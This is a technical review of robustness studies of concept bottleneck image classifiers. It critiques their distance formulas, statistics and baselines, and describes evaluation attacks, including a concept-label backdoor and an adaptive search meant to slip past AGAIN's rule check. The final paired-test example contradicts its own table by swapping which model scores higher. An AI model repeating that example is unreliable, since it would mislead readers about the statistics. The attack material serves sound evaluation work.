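The formula can still produce enormous numbers because it doesn't keep the scores between 0 and 1. For example, in a model with one concept, s, the albatross might lead the auklet by 0.001s + 4.2. At s = 1 the lead is 4.201, and the formula gives a distance of 4,201. The concept score would have to fall to −4,200 to change the class. This model is "robust" because the constant determines the class for any score between 0 and 1. With 312 concepts, the scores can contribute at most 17.7 to d, so the constants must account for the rest of any larger value.

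This is probably part of what happened to SPECTRA. The training term rewards a large d, and the easiest way to increase d is to shrink the differences between the classes' weights while the constants stay large. The fall in accuracy from 72.2% to 46.0% fits this explanation. Always guessing the same one of the 15 species would give an accuracy of about 7%, so the model must still use some concepts. It may ignore them only when choosing between certain species.

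The calculation may also have inflated the figures. The longer of Sridhar's two formulas gives the distance to a point where all the classes are nearly tied, which can be much further away than the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Both formulas also give a large distance when the true class is far behind, so a badly misclassified bird can count as robust. Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause because the distance comes from a formula, not from a step-by-step search that could stall.

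If changing the concept scores can't change the class, users can't fix a wrong class by correcting the scores. A birdwatcher who corrected the beak shape, for example, would still get the same wrong species. Supplying the true concepts and checking whether accuracy improves would show whether SPECTRA has protected the class stage or disconnected it from the concepts. Sridhar does not report this test.

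The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs the rise to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of only 2.2%, but the model that reached 4,249.58 lost 10.6 points. The 2.2% loss comes from the model with λ_s = 0.083, which has a reported change of 14.30. Sridhar recommends λ_s = 0.083, so that row is the one to quote, subject to the doubts above.

### From concept scores back to pixels

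An attacker usually controls the image and can't set the concept scores directly. Sridhar uses a Lipschitz bound to relate changes in the scores to changes in the image. If the concept scores never change by more than L times the change in the pixels, then moving the scores by a distance d requires a pixel change of at least d/L. The bound is correct, but he doesn't measure L, which can be very large for a deep network. With L = 1,000, a concept distance of 14.30 would guarantee only that the pixels have to change by at least 0.0143 in total.

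He also states that a larger concept change always needs a larger pixel change, which does not follow. Suppose one concept's score moves by 10 for each unit of pixel change and another's by 0.1. Moving the first score by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 0.05, while moving the second by only 0.4 takes 4.

SPECTRA's extra loss term does nothing to reduce L. In the training algorithm, the term depends on the annotated concepts and the weights of the class stage, so its gradient never reaches the concept stage, which turns pixels into scores. Sinha and colleagues attacked the concept stage, so there is no reason to expect SPECTRA to stop their erasures. The only evidence from perturbed images is two examples, one with PGD and one with noise, in which the ordinary model changes its prediction and SPECTRA does not. Sridhar gives no success rate over a test set and doesn't measure whether the concepts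 stayed the same.

A count of changed concepts would be easier to interpret than a distance. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many concepts in their image generator can flip before the classifier's prediction might change. This count can't exceed the total number of concepts, so an impossible value would be obvious.

### The claim to be first

Sridhar describes his paper as the first systematic study of concept-level adversarial attacks on CBMs. Sinha and colleagues made almost the same claim in 2023, but he doesn't cite them. Nor does he cite *CAT* (2024), which plants a hidden trigger in the concept labels during training so that a particular combination of concepts later produces the attacker's chosen class. Sinha and Zhang's 2025 survey already listed attacks through the image and attacks on the concept scores under separate headings, and it put *CAT* and a defence against it under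 the second.

Sridhar's contribution may be the distance formula and its use as a training term. The formula is useful for comparing CBMs whose class stages are linear, as long as the tester keeps every score between 0 and 1 and reports how well the model responds to corrected concepts.

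## Testing whether a concept bottleneck makes predictions more robust

Researchers disagree about whether predicting through concepts makes the predicted class harder to change. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* that CBMs, especially sequentially trained ones, keep more of their accuracy under attack than ordinary convolutional networks. Others cite Sinha and colleagues for the opposite view, that a bottleneck gives an attacker another target. The two findings are compatible because the first is about the predicted class and the second is about the concepts behind it. Zhang and colleagues tried to reconcile them in 2026 by testing an ordinary classifier and a CBM on the same backbone.

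### Accuracy under attack

Rasheed and colleagues trained three models with identical layers on each of two datasets, CUB and C-MNIST (the version of MNIST with concept labels). The models were a sequential CBM, a joint CBM, and a CNN that learned only from the class labels. The researchers attacked the predicted class with PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget and full access to each model.

On MNIST, the sequential CBM, the joint CBM and the CNN had similar accuracy without an attack. At attack budgets above 0.1, the sequential CBM was 2.15 points more accurate than the joint CBM and 3.67 points more accurate than the CNN. On CUB, the CNN was the most accurate on clean images and at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. At 0.005, the sequential CBM was 9.03 points more accurate than the joint CBM and 10.7 points more accurate than the CNN.

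The paper does not specify the pixel scale for the CUB budgets. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the budgets are tiny. A budget of 0.001 would be about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the image as an ordinary file would erase the perturbation, and the CNN's early lead would matter little in practice. But the CBM's 10.7-point lead occurs at a larger budget, about a sixth of the 0.03 that testers commonly allow for photographs.

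Adversarial training reversed the result on CUB: the CNN beat both CBMs by about nine points and generalised better to budgets it had not been trained on. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that the CNN adapts more easily because its predictions do not depend on a fixed list of concepts. On MNIST the CNN was only slightly better, and the joint CBM sometimes generalised better to larger budgets.

They also attacked the adversarially trained models with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The CNN did best against both on CUB, while the best model on MNIST depended on the attack and the budget. The abstract nevertheless credits CBMs with "improved defense capabilities against a range of adversarial attacks". The results support the narrower claim that, without adversarial training, sequential CBMs resist PGD better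 at some budgets.

Adding concepts did not steadily improve robustness either. On MNIST, Rasheed and colleagues gradually added concepts such as closed loops and intersecting lines. On attacked images, the CNN remained the least accurate model, but the joint CBM's accuracy rose and fell as the number of concepts grew.

### The filtering argument

Rasheed and colleagues explain the CBM's advantage by saying that concepts filter out irrelevant variation in the image. They measure a model's vulnerability by ‖∇ₓf(x)‖, the length of the gradient of its output with respect to the input. For a CBM with concept stage g and class stage h, the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

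∇ₓh(g(x)) = ∇ₓg(x) · ∇_c h(c), with c = g(x).

They argue that the product must be smaller than an ordinary network's gradient because g keeps only relevant information, but this assumes the reduction they set out to prove. The chain rule applies to any network split in two at any layer, including their own CNN, and it does not limit the size of either factor. For example, if a concept score rises by 50 per unit of pixel change and has a weight of 2 in the class stage, the slope is 100, and an ordinary network could easily have a smaller one.

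Their second argument defines the information lost through the concepts as H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X), where H is the uncertainty that remains about the class Y given the image X, with or without the concepts C. In a CBM, the concepts are a function of the image, so C adds no information to X and the difference is always zero.

Rasheed and colleagues also appeal to the information bottleneck principle, which says that a network should keep only the information it needs to predict the label. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) tested networks trained this way and found that their accuracy under attack varied with the random seed. Unreliable gradients, which make an attack miss perturbations that work, may have caused part of that variation. They could also explain the sequential CBM's lead. Rasheed and colleagues describe no check for this, such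 as testing the CBM on perturbations that fooled the CNN.

### A generator with editable concepts

Zhang and colleagues object that small pixel perturbations have no meaning, so they perturbed their image generator instead. They either added noise to its latent code (the random numbers it starts from) or swapped concepts. The generator stores each concept as two numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a swap exchanges them. Black wings, for example, might become wings of another colour. The generator has 15 concepts for CUB and 18 for RIVAL-10.

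The two classifiers were a ResNet-50 and a post hoc CBM on the same backbone. The researchers kept only generated images that both models put in the same class and drew five random sets of 200. The table shows how often each model's prediction changed on CUB.

| Perturbation | ResNet-50 | CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
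| Latent noise, 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts swapped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM changed class more often at every budget, but by at most 4.4 points. All nine differences were significant at the 0.05 level before correction. Because running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, the researchers applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. Only the five-concept swap remained significant.

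Even for that result, we can't tell from the p-values whether another pair of trained models would differ in the same way, because the five sets could share images and the researchers varied the images but not the training. On RIVAL-10, the two models hardly differed. The strongest latent noise changed 0.02% of each model's predictions, and swapping ten concepts changed 6.2% of the ResNet's predictions and 6.1% of the CBM's.

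A low flip rate after concept swaps is not necessarily better, as with the CBM's concept outputs. If the generator swaps ten of a bird's 15 attributes, the new picture may well show a different species, in which case the prediction should change.

The researchers also used a stronger version of PGD to search for the worst changes to the generator's latent code or concepts. The next table shows the remaining accuracy on generated CUB images.

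| What the attack changes | Budget | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM did better against latent attacks and worse against concept attacks. Zhang and colleagues reconcile the earlier findings by arguing that a bottleneck reduces the effect of irrelevant variation but also gives attackers a new point of attack. The second claim does not fit the experiment well, because the attack changed the generator's concepts, not the CBM's concept scores, and both classifiers then received an ordinary image. The CBM may have done worse because it relies more on the attributes that the attack changed.

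The table is also weak evidence for a ranking. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, not a direct comparison, and don't report how much the results vary between runs. The percentages suggest that the test used about 200 images, so the gap in the last row would be only six images.

### Similar classes, longer lists and prototypes

To find out when a bottleneck helps, Zhang and colleagues added new ImageNet classes to the ten in RIVAL-10. A language model picked some classes that resemble the original ones and some that don't. The 18 concepts stayed the same. They ran the test with two backbones, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. With latent noise of 0.5, predictions changed this often:

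| Classes added | ResNet-50 | CBM on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | CBM on DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 similar | 9.9% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| 10 dissimilar | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Every model was less stable under latent noise when classes were similar, as expected from the closer boundaries between them. The researchers conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. Their ResNet-50 results support this, but with DenseNet-161 the CBM was the less stable model. The CBM was also less stable on CUB, where many of the 200 bird species look alike. The benefit therefore depends on the backbone, and the evidence does not support a general recommendation.

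Dissimilar classes do not always make predictions more robust. When the researchers swapped ten concepts, DenseNet-161 changed 35.5% of its predictions with the dissimilar classes and 14.1% with the similar ones.

They next varied the number of concepts, using a language model to suggest extra ones. With ten concepts swapped, predictions changed as follows:

| Concepts in the list | ResNet-50 | CBM |
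|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 27 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 36 | 2.7% | 3.1% |

Most of the change in the CBM's flip rate probably has nothing to do with the bottleneck, because the rate closely followed that of an ordinary ResNet. The ResNet has no concept list, so the change in its flip rate must come from the generated images. Ten swaps also change more than half of an 18-concept list but just over a quarter of a 36-concept one. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that some of the extra concepts are redundant and others correlated, which could help or harm the CBM.

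Finally, they tested PixPNet, the prototype network that limits how much of the image each feature depends on. On 400 generated CUB images that PixPNet and the ResNet classified the same way, PixPNet's prediction changed more often than the ResNet's in all four settings, by 2.6 to 4.8 points. They recorded only the predicted class, so we can't tell whether the prototypes moved to other parts of the bird.

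All these comparisons use generated images, and real photographs may give different results. Keeping only images on which the models agree gives both the same starting prediction, but that prediction can be wrong, and this selection probably removes many difficult images near a class boundary. Most importantly, Rasheed and colleagues found an advantage for sequential training, but a post hoc CBM on a frozen backbone is neither sequentially nor jointly trained in their sense, so these experiments do not test that finding.

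### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Randomized smoothing gives the mathematical guarantee that a failed attack cannot, although the guarantee applies to a modified classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the latent code like this:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the code and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Generate a picture from each copy, classify it, and count the votes for each class.
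3. From the counts, calculate p_A, a cautious lower bound on the winning class's probability, and p_B, a cautious upper bound on the runner-up's.
4. If p_A is not greater than p_B, give no answer. Otherwise output the winning class and the certified radius.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Suppose σ = 0.10, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is about −1.28, the radius is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.128. No change to the latent code of length 0.128 or less can alter the smoothed class. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the probabilities with 1,000 samples, and the researchers set the confidence level at 95%.

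At σ = 0.10 on CUB, the smoothed ResNet kept the reference class on 81.7% of images with an average radius of 0.103, while the CBM kept it on 77.2% with an average radius of 0.092. PixPNet kept it on 82.9% but had an average radius of only 0.068. The averages exclude images that a model misclassified or abstained on, so failing on difficult images can raise a model's average radius. Accuracy and radius should therefore be reported together.

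Two models can have equal radii without being equally robust. On the 27-concept version of RIVAL-10 at σ = 0.10, the radii were 0.2513 for the ResNet and 0.2511 for the CBM. Both had reached the test's maximum, because even if all 1,000 samples vote for the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is only about 0.994, which limits the radius to about 0.251. Finding out whether one model is more robust would require more samples.

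The second certificate covers concept swaps. The noise flips each of the generator's concepts independently with probability ρ, and the certificate gives a whole number Δ such that, again with 95% confidence, no set of Δ or fewer swaps can change the smoothed class.

Suppose ρ = 0.10, so the noise flips any given concept in 10% of samples, and the winning class has 95% of the vote while its only rival has 5%. In the worst case for a single swap, all the rival's votes come from the 10% of samples in which the noise flips the concept the attacker will swap, and the rival wins half of those samples. After the swap, samples like these make up 90% of the total, so the rival's share rises to 45%. The original class still wins with 55%, so the certificate covers one swap. If the winning class had started with 94%, the rival could reach 54%, and the certificate would fail.

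On CUB, where one swap changes the unsmoothed ResNet's prediction on 43% of images, almost no image met this standard. At ρ = 0.10, the average certified number of swaps was 0.002 for the ResNet and 0.001 for the CBM. On RIVAL-10, the average was about 1.8 for both models. In the separate test with PixPNet, each model had a certificate against at least one swap on at most 1.75% of the 400 images.

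Both certificates guarantee only the smoothed class, so neither covers the explanation. They also apply only to changes made through the generator, so they do not protect a photograph against arbitrary pixel changes. A tester could certify the CBM's concepts by taking a similar vote on whether each one is present. The class stage would then have to use these smoothed concepts, or the concepts would no longer explain its prediction.

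### Keeping the class when an attribute is wrong

Chen and Zhao accept that an attack may change some attributes and try to protect the class anyway. Their starting point is the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC). One part of an NPC is a network that predicts a probability for each value of every attribute, such as red or blue for colour. The other part, the circuit, is a probabilistic model that gives the probability of each class for any combination of attributes. The score for class y is

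Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | a),

where a runs over every combination of attributes. P(a | x) is the product of the separate attribute probabilities, because the model treats the attributes as independent once the image is known.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a no-entry sign is red and circular with a bar, and a one-way sign is blue and square with an arrow. An attack on a picture of the no-entry sign lowers the probability of "red" to 0.1 and raises "blue" to 0.9, but leaves "circle" and "bar" at 0.95 each. The combination with the most weight is now a blue circle with a bar, at 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. No sign in the training data has this combination, so the circuit's output for it may be poor. If the circuit gives "one-way" a probability of 0.8 for this combination, the NPC predicts a one-way sign.

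The robust version, RNPC, uses the same two trained parts but combines them differently. For each class, it groups attribute combinations around the common ones. If the classes always differ in at least d attributes, each group also includes combinations that differ from a common one in up to r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ attributes, much as an error-correcting code tolerates a few wrong digits. The two signs differ in three attributes, so r = 1, and the blue circle with a bar belongs to the no-entry group. That group's total probability is about 0.91, so RNPC predicts a no-entry sign, although its predicted color would still be blue.

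Chen and Zhao also prove that an NPC's class probabilities cannot shift by more than its attribute probabilities do, so the circuit does not amplify the effect of an attack on the attributes. The proof relies on the circuit averaging fixed class probabilities over the predicted attributes, and it would work for any class stage that does the same. A linear class stage in a CBM has no such guarantee, because large weights can magnify a small change in the concept scores.

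They compared NPC and RNPC with a standard CBM and with DCR, a concept model that predicts through learned logical rules. All four exceeded 98% accuracy on clean images from four datasets. The main attack used PGD to make one attribute wrong at a time:

- On MNIST-Add5, where the task is to add five digits and each digit is an attribute, NPC's accuracy fell below 40% at a budget of 0.11, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. The CBM and DCR did worse than both.
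- On synthetic faces with eight attributes, NPC and RNPC performed almost equally well, and both beat the other two models.
- On traffic signs, NPC and RNPC led at small budgets, but the lead shrank as the budget grew. Attacking one attribute often damaged others too, probably because the network had learned to use shape as a clue to colour, for example. Adversarial training reduced this problem and restored the lead.

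RNPC's advantage was greatest when at most r attributes were attacked. On MNIST-Add5, where r is 2, it led the best baseline by up to 37 points with two digits attacked. These attacks targeted the attributes, so one aimed directly at the class score might do more damage. The comparison shows that one class stage can be more robust than another, but it doesn't include a network without a bottleneck, so it can't show whether adding a bottleneck improves robustness.

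A larger r does not always improve robustness. When Chen and Zhao set r to 5 on MNIST-Add5, every group included every combination, so the prediction no longer depended on the picture. The attack did not change RNPC's accuracy, but that accuracy was only 29.9%. Accuracy under attack was highest at r = 2, the value that the formula gives.

The formula also shows that RNPC will struggle when classes differ in too few attributes. Chen and Zhao built their datasets so that classes differed in at least three, but some classes in the full traffic-sign dataset differ in only one. In that case r = 0, and RNPC cannot tolerate even one wrong attribute. Chen and Zhao suggest repeating an attribute in the annotations to increase the distance between classes. However, if the network makes the same prediction for both copies, an attack that changes one will change the other, and the extra distance gives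 no real protection. New attributes that depend on different parts of the image would be more useful, but someone would have to label them.

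## Comparing a new architecture with the baselines

RNPC is designed to keep the predicted class right when some attributes are wrong. AGAIN, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, instead assumes that the predicted class is right and uses it to repair the concepts. They compared it with 14 baselines on three datasets and report large gains, but much of the gain comes from information that most of the baselines did not have.

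### Rules that connect concepts and classes

AGAIN adds two steps to an ordinary CBM. After the CBM scores the concepts and predicts a class, AGAIN checks whether the concepts and the class fit together. If they don't, it changes some of the concepts and predicts the class again from the corrected list. The check should catch contradictions like the one in the paper's opening example, where an attacked network still classifies a picture as a dog but explains this with "wings" and "plume".

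Each rule links a concept with a class, or one concept with another. A coexistence rule, A ⇔ B, holds when A and B are both present or both absent, and an exclusion rule, A ⊕ B, holds when exactly one is present. The rules form a factor graph, a network with one node for each concept, class and rule, in which each rule is connected to the concepts or classes it links. Rule i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 that measures its reliability, and a value ψᵢ that is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't.

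For a given class, the probability of a list of concepts is

P = exp(Σ wᵢψᵢ) / Z,

where Z adds up the same exponential over every possible list. AGAIN accepts a list if P is greater than the highest possible P multiplied by a tolerance between 0 and 1. Otherwise it flags the list as damaged.

For CUB, the rules come from scores between 0 and 100 that describe how strongly each attribute goes with each species. A score near 100 becomes a coexistence rule, and a score near 0 becomes an exclusion rule. To link two attributes, Li and colleagues correlate the attributes' scores across all 200 species. A correlation above 0.8 gives a coexistence rule, and one below −0.5 gives an exclusion rule. This produces 11,300 rules between attributes and species and 3,763 between attributes.

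### Checking and correcting a bird

Suppose the predicted class is "bird" and there are two rules, "wings ⇔ bird" with weight 1 and "beak ⇔ bird" with weight 0.5. Four lists of concepts are possible.

| Concepts present | Weight of satisfied rules | Exponential | Probability | Result at tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings and beak | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.455 | Accepted |
| Wings only | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.276 | Accepted |
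| Beak only | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.167 | Flagged |
| Neither | 0 | 1.00 | 0.102 | Flagged |

The threshold is 0.228, half the highest probability of 0.455. A bird without a beak passes because the beak rule has a low weight, but a bird without wings does not.

Z cancels because it is the same on both sides of the comparison. This matters for CUB, where 112 concepts allow about 5 × 10³³ different lists. AGAIN then only has to compare weights. It flags a list if the total weight of its satisfied rules is below the best possible total by at least −ln(tolerance), which is 0.69 at a tolerance of 0.5. The experiments used a tolerance of 0.9, which lowers this threshold to 0.105, so AGAIN would also flag the bird without a beak.

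To correct a flagged list, AGAIN does the following:

1. For each broken rule, consider every way of switching its concepts on or off. A rule with one concept allows one switch, and a rule with two concepts allows three combinations.
2. For each option, add the weights of the rules it would repair and subtract the weights of those it would break, including neighbouring rules that share a concept.
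3. Keep the best option for each rule.
4. Make all these changes together and give the corrected concepts to the class stage.

With "beak only", the one broken rule is "wings ⇔ bird". Switching wings on gains a weight of 1, so the corrected list has both wings and a beak. (The paper's text says that step 1 visits the satisfied rules, but its algorithm visits the broken ones, which makes more sense.)

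Taken literally, the rules fail when several classes share a concept. For example, the rules "wings ⇔ bat" and "wings ⇔ butterfly" could be added, each with weight 1, while "bird" remains the predicted class. If wings are present, the bird rule holds but the two new rules fail, because the picture shows neither a bat nor a butterfly. If wings are absent, only the bird rule fails, so the formula gives a higher probability to a bird without wings. Many CUB species share attributes, so a working program presumably applies only the rules for the predicted class, or one-way rules such as "if bird, then wings". Anyone reimplementing AGAIN as a baseline would first have to decide how to apply the rules.

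### The results

The comparison uses two datasets besides CUB. MIMIC-III EWS contains hospital records of 17,289 patients. A model uses 15 measurements to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as vital signs move away from normal. It explains the score with 22 concepts, such as body temperature and blood pressure. Synthetic-MNIST contains 79,261 images, each made of four different handwritten digits. The digits are the concepts, and their combination determines which of 12 classes the image belongs to.

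Li and colleagues call a perturbation "known" if they retrained the concept models on it and "unknown" otherwise, so the distinction should matter only for the retrained models.

Their main measure, rule agreement, scores how well the explanation satisfies the rules, with 100 as the best value. The table gives it at a budget of 32 for CUB and MIMIC-III EWS, and a budget of 8 for Synthetic-MNIST. In each cell, the result for the known perturbation comes first.

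| Model | CUB | MIMIC-III EWS | Synthetic-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 39.4, 39.4 | 39.8, 30.7 | 86.8, 86.3 |
| Retrained CBM | 59.6, 39.7 | 60.9, 40.8 | 90.4, 86.3 |
| Best concept model, retrained or not | 78.5, 66.7 | 77.3, 69.4 | 90.7, 88.9 |
| Best model with outside knowledge | 85.7, 85.7 | 84.4, 84.4 | 96.7, 96.7 |
| AGAIN | 91.5, 92.1 | 94.2, 92.3 | 95.6, 97.8 |

AGAIN has a large lead over the concept models on CUB and MIMIC-III EWS. Retraining lowered the standard CBM's rule agreement on clean CUB images from 96.3 to 93.4. AGAIN avoided this drop, staying at 96.3, and added only milliseconds per prediction.

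AGAIN's lead is less consistent elsewhere. At the smallest CUB budget, 4, the retrained CBM scored 92.9 under the known perturbation and AGAIN scored 92.4, although the paper claims that AGAIN beats every concept model across the budgets. On Synthetic-MNIST, DKAA, a model that uses outside knowledge to detect perturbed inputs, did slightly better than AGAIN under the known perturbation. For the same dataset at a budget of 8, the text reports an average gain of 41.83% over the retrained models, but the scores in the table give about 14%.

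AGAIN also has higher concept accuracy, which compares the explanation with the concept labels. At the largest budget, with the known perturbation, it got about 7 of the 112 CUB attributes wrong, while the best baseline got about 16 wrong. On MIMIC-III EWS, AGAIN got about 1.5 of the 22 concepts wrong, and the best baseline about 2.6.

Some of the reported numbers need checking. In the table of class accuracy on CUB, seven of AGAIN's eight results on perturbed images exactly match those of the retrained Hard AR (the CBM with hard concepts and a side channel), including the measure of spread. The six models with outside knowledge mostly have identical results for the two perturbations, which the paper attributes to the models not being retrained. But two attacks can affect the same fixed model differently, as they did with the standard CBM on MIMIC-III EWS. The printed formula for rule agreement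 is also wrong, since it gives 1.21 for the bird with wings and a beak, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

### How much of the lead comes from the rules

AGAIN rewrites its explanations to satisfy 15,063 rules, and rule agreement measures how well an explanation satisfies those same rules, so AGAIN will naturally score well. The concept models were not given the rules. Their low scores show that attacks break the rules, but not that AGAIN's way of using the rules is better than another.

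An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the effect of the rules from that of the factor graph by applying the rules without the graph and its weights. On CUB, at a budget of 32 and with the unknown perturbation, rule agreement was 39.4 for the standard CBM, 86.1 with the rules alone and 92.1 with the factor graph. The rules alone account for about 47 of the 53 points gained. The factor graph added about 5 points over the rules alone on MIMIC-III EWS and about 3 on Synthetic-MNIST.

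The models with outside knowledge are closer competitors, but they didn't receive everything that AGAIN did. The strongest two on CUB, MBM and C-HMCNN, use only the rules between concepts. When Li and colleagues restricted AGAIN to those rules, it did worse than both:

| Model on CUB | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIN, rules between concepts only | 91.4 | 86.8 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
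| C-HMCNN | 93.6 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 85.0 |
| MBM | 93.5 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| AGAIN, rules between concepts and classes only | 92.5 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| AGAIN, all rules | 94.5 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 92.1 |

AGAIN outperforms MBM and C-HMCNN only when it also has the rules that link concepts to classes. Giving the other two models equivalent information might close the gap.

Concept accuracy is only a partly independent check on CUB. If the labels follow the preprocessing of Koh and colleagues, as the 112 concepts suggest, they assign attributes by species. AGAIN's rules, about 56 per species, do the same. A simpler model could predict the species with any image network and print that species' attributes from a table. A perturbation could change this explanation only by changing the predicted species. The explanation would be correct for every correctly classified image, but it would show nothing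 about what the network detected. The comparison should include such a lookup table as a baseline to show how much of AGAIN's result requires detecting the bird's attributes in the image.

The same trick works on Synthetic-MNIST, where the class determines the four digits. It works less well on MIMIC-III EWS, because two patients can have the same warning score with different vital signs. AGAIN's higher concept accuracy there is therefore the best evidence for the method. But it is unclear what a budget of 32 means for a medical record. If it applied to raw measurements, it would allow a change that is plausible for heart rate but impossible for body temperature.

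Li and colleagues also try to prove that rules improve concept accuracy. They derive a lower bound on accuracy that rises with the number of rules, if correct concepts satisfy the rules more often than incorrect ones. Without rules the bound is zero, and they conclude that accuracy must be lower without them. This doesn't follow, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any accuracy, so a CBM without rules could still be more accurate than AGAIN.

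### When the predicted class is wrong

AGAIN never changes the predicted class during the correction, which assumes that an attack leaves the class unchanged. The attacks in the test have to meet this condition, but a real attacker could also change the class.

Suppose an attack on a picture of a bird changes the class to "dog" but leaves the concepts, wings and beak, intact. Both rules fail, because wings and a beak are present but the class "bird" is not. The correct explanation has a probability of 0.102, well below the threshold, so AGAIN flags it, switches both concepts off and passes the result to the class stage. This removes the evidence that would have shown a user that "dog" was wrong.

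Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong class prediction leads to wrong corrections, but leave this limitation to future work. It already matters on clean inputs, where AGAIN's class accuracy was 62.5% on CUB and 55.1% on MIMIC-III EWS, so the class that guides the correction is wrong in more than a third of cases. Rule agreement does not measure this error because it uses the predicted class. A model that mistakes an albatross for a gull and lists a gull's attributes can get a perfect score.

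Rules that link concepts to classes can also remove a correct but unusual finding from an explanation. Two knees with the same severity grade can have different bone spurs, and a strict rule would make their explanations more alike. AGAIN suits tasks where the class largely determines the concepts, but users also learn the least from a separate list of concepts in those tasks.

### Aiming the search at the corrected list

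The attacks on AGAIN were not adaptive. They used the objectives that Sinha and colleagues designed for CBMs, which target the raw concept scores. Those scores are the explanation in a standard CBM, but AGAIN corrects them before showing the user the final list. The attacks therefore targeted the baselines' explanations but not AGAIN's.

The results fit this account. On CUB, AGAIN flagged 97.3% of perturbed inputs at the smallest budget and 99.3% at the largest, because bigger changes to the concepts break more rules. An attacker who knew about the check would look for changes that break few rules. In the bird example, erasing "beak" goes undetected at a tolerance of 0.5. On CUB, the easiest targets would probably be attributes not strongly associated with the predicted species, because few rules would restore them.

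An adaptive search could subtract a penalty for broken rules from the usual attack objective. The correction switches concepts abruptly, so it gives no useful gradient, and the search would apply the penalty to the raw scores instead. For "wings ⇔ bird" with the class "bird", the penalty could be the rule's weight times (1 − the wings score). The tester would then run each candidate image through all of AGAIN and count the changes in the corrected list. A second search should try to change the class, to measure how often the correction then removes true concepts.

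Without such tests, AGAIN's flat curve across the budgets shows that it can repair damage to the concepts from attacks that ignore the rules, but the curve is little evidence of how well it would handle an attacker who knows them.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

The problems with the AGAIN comparison, and with the tests in earlier sections, suggest a procedure that a tester can follow in order.

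1. **Match the models' inputs and parts.** Use the same backbone and the same list of concepts for every model. If the new model uses rules or other outside knowledge, at least one baseline should use them too. It is also worth repeating the test with a longer concept list, because the small difference between the two classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested changed direction when the list grew from 27 to 36 concepts.
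2. **Tune the baselines.** Give each model the same number of trials to find good settings, and compare its clean accuracy with published figures. AGAIN's 62.5% on CUB is well below the 76% to 80% that Koh and colleagues reported for their CBMs, and the retrained baselines are equally low. Models with such low accuracy may not represent what CBMs can do.
3. **Train the CBM in more than one way.** Joint and sequential training can rank differently depending on the attack, so the paper should report both.
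4. **Add a robustly trained baseline.** If possible, train the new model in the same way as well.
5. **Attack what the user sees.** Run a worst-case search against each model's final explanation, with the same number of steps and random starting points. Then try each model's perturbed images on the other models, to check for a stalled search.
6. **Use several budgets.** Start with one too small to matter and continue until the attack nearly always succeeds on the weakest model. One budget can hide a crossing, such as the retrained CBM's slight lead over AGAIN at a budget of 4.
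7. **Repeat the training and compare in pairs.** Train every model with several random seeds, use the same data split and test images for each pair, and test the differences.
8. **Report every excluded input.** State how many images each model lost to each filter, and give the result on the images that all models kept.

Pairing matters because some data splits are harder than others. Suppose a tester trains a baseline and a new model on five splits and measures the share of concepts that an attack erases:

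| Split | Baseline | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 2 | 68% | 64% | 4 |
| 3 | 73% | 70% | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 61% | 3 |
| 5 | 65% | 63% | 2 |

The new model averages 66% and the baseline 63%, and each varies by about five points between splits. An unpaired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.35, which is not significant. A paired t-test uses only the last column, where the new model scores higher on every split by a similar margin, and gives a p-value below 0.001.

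The number of seeds also limits what a test can show. A simple test that assumes no particular distribution gives the probability that chance alone would make every difference point the same way. The two-sided probability is 25% with three seeds, as Sinha and colleagues used, and 12.5% with four repetitions, as Li and colleagues used. It falls below 5% only with six or more. A t-test can reach significance with fewer, but only by assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution.

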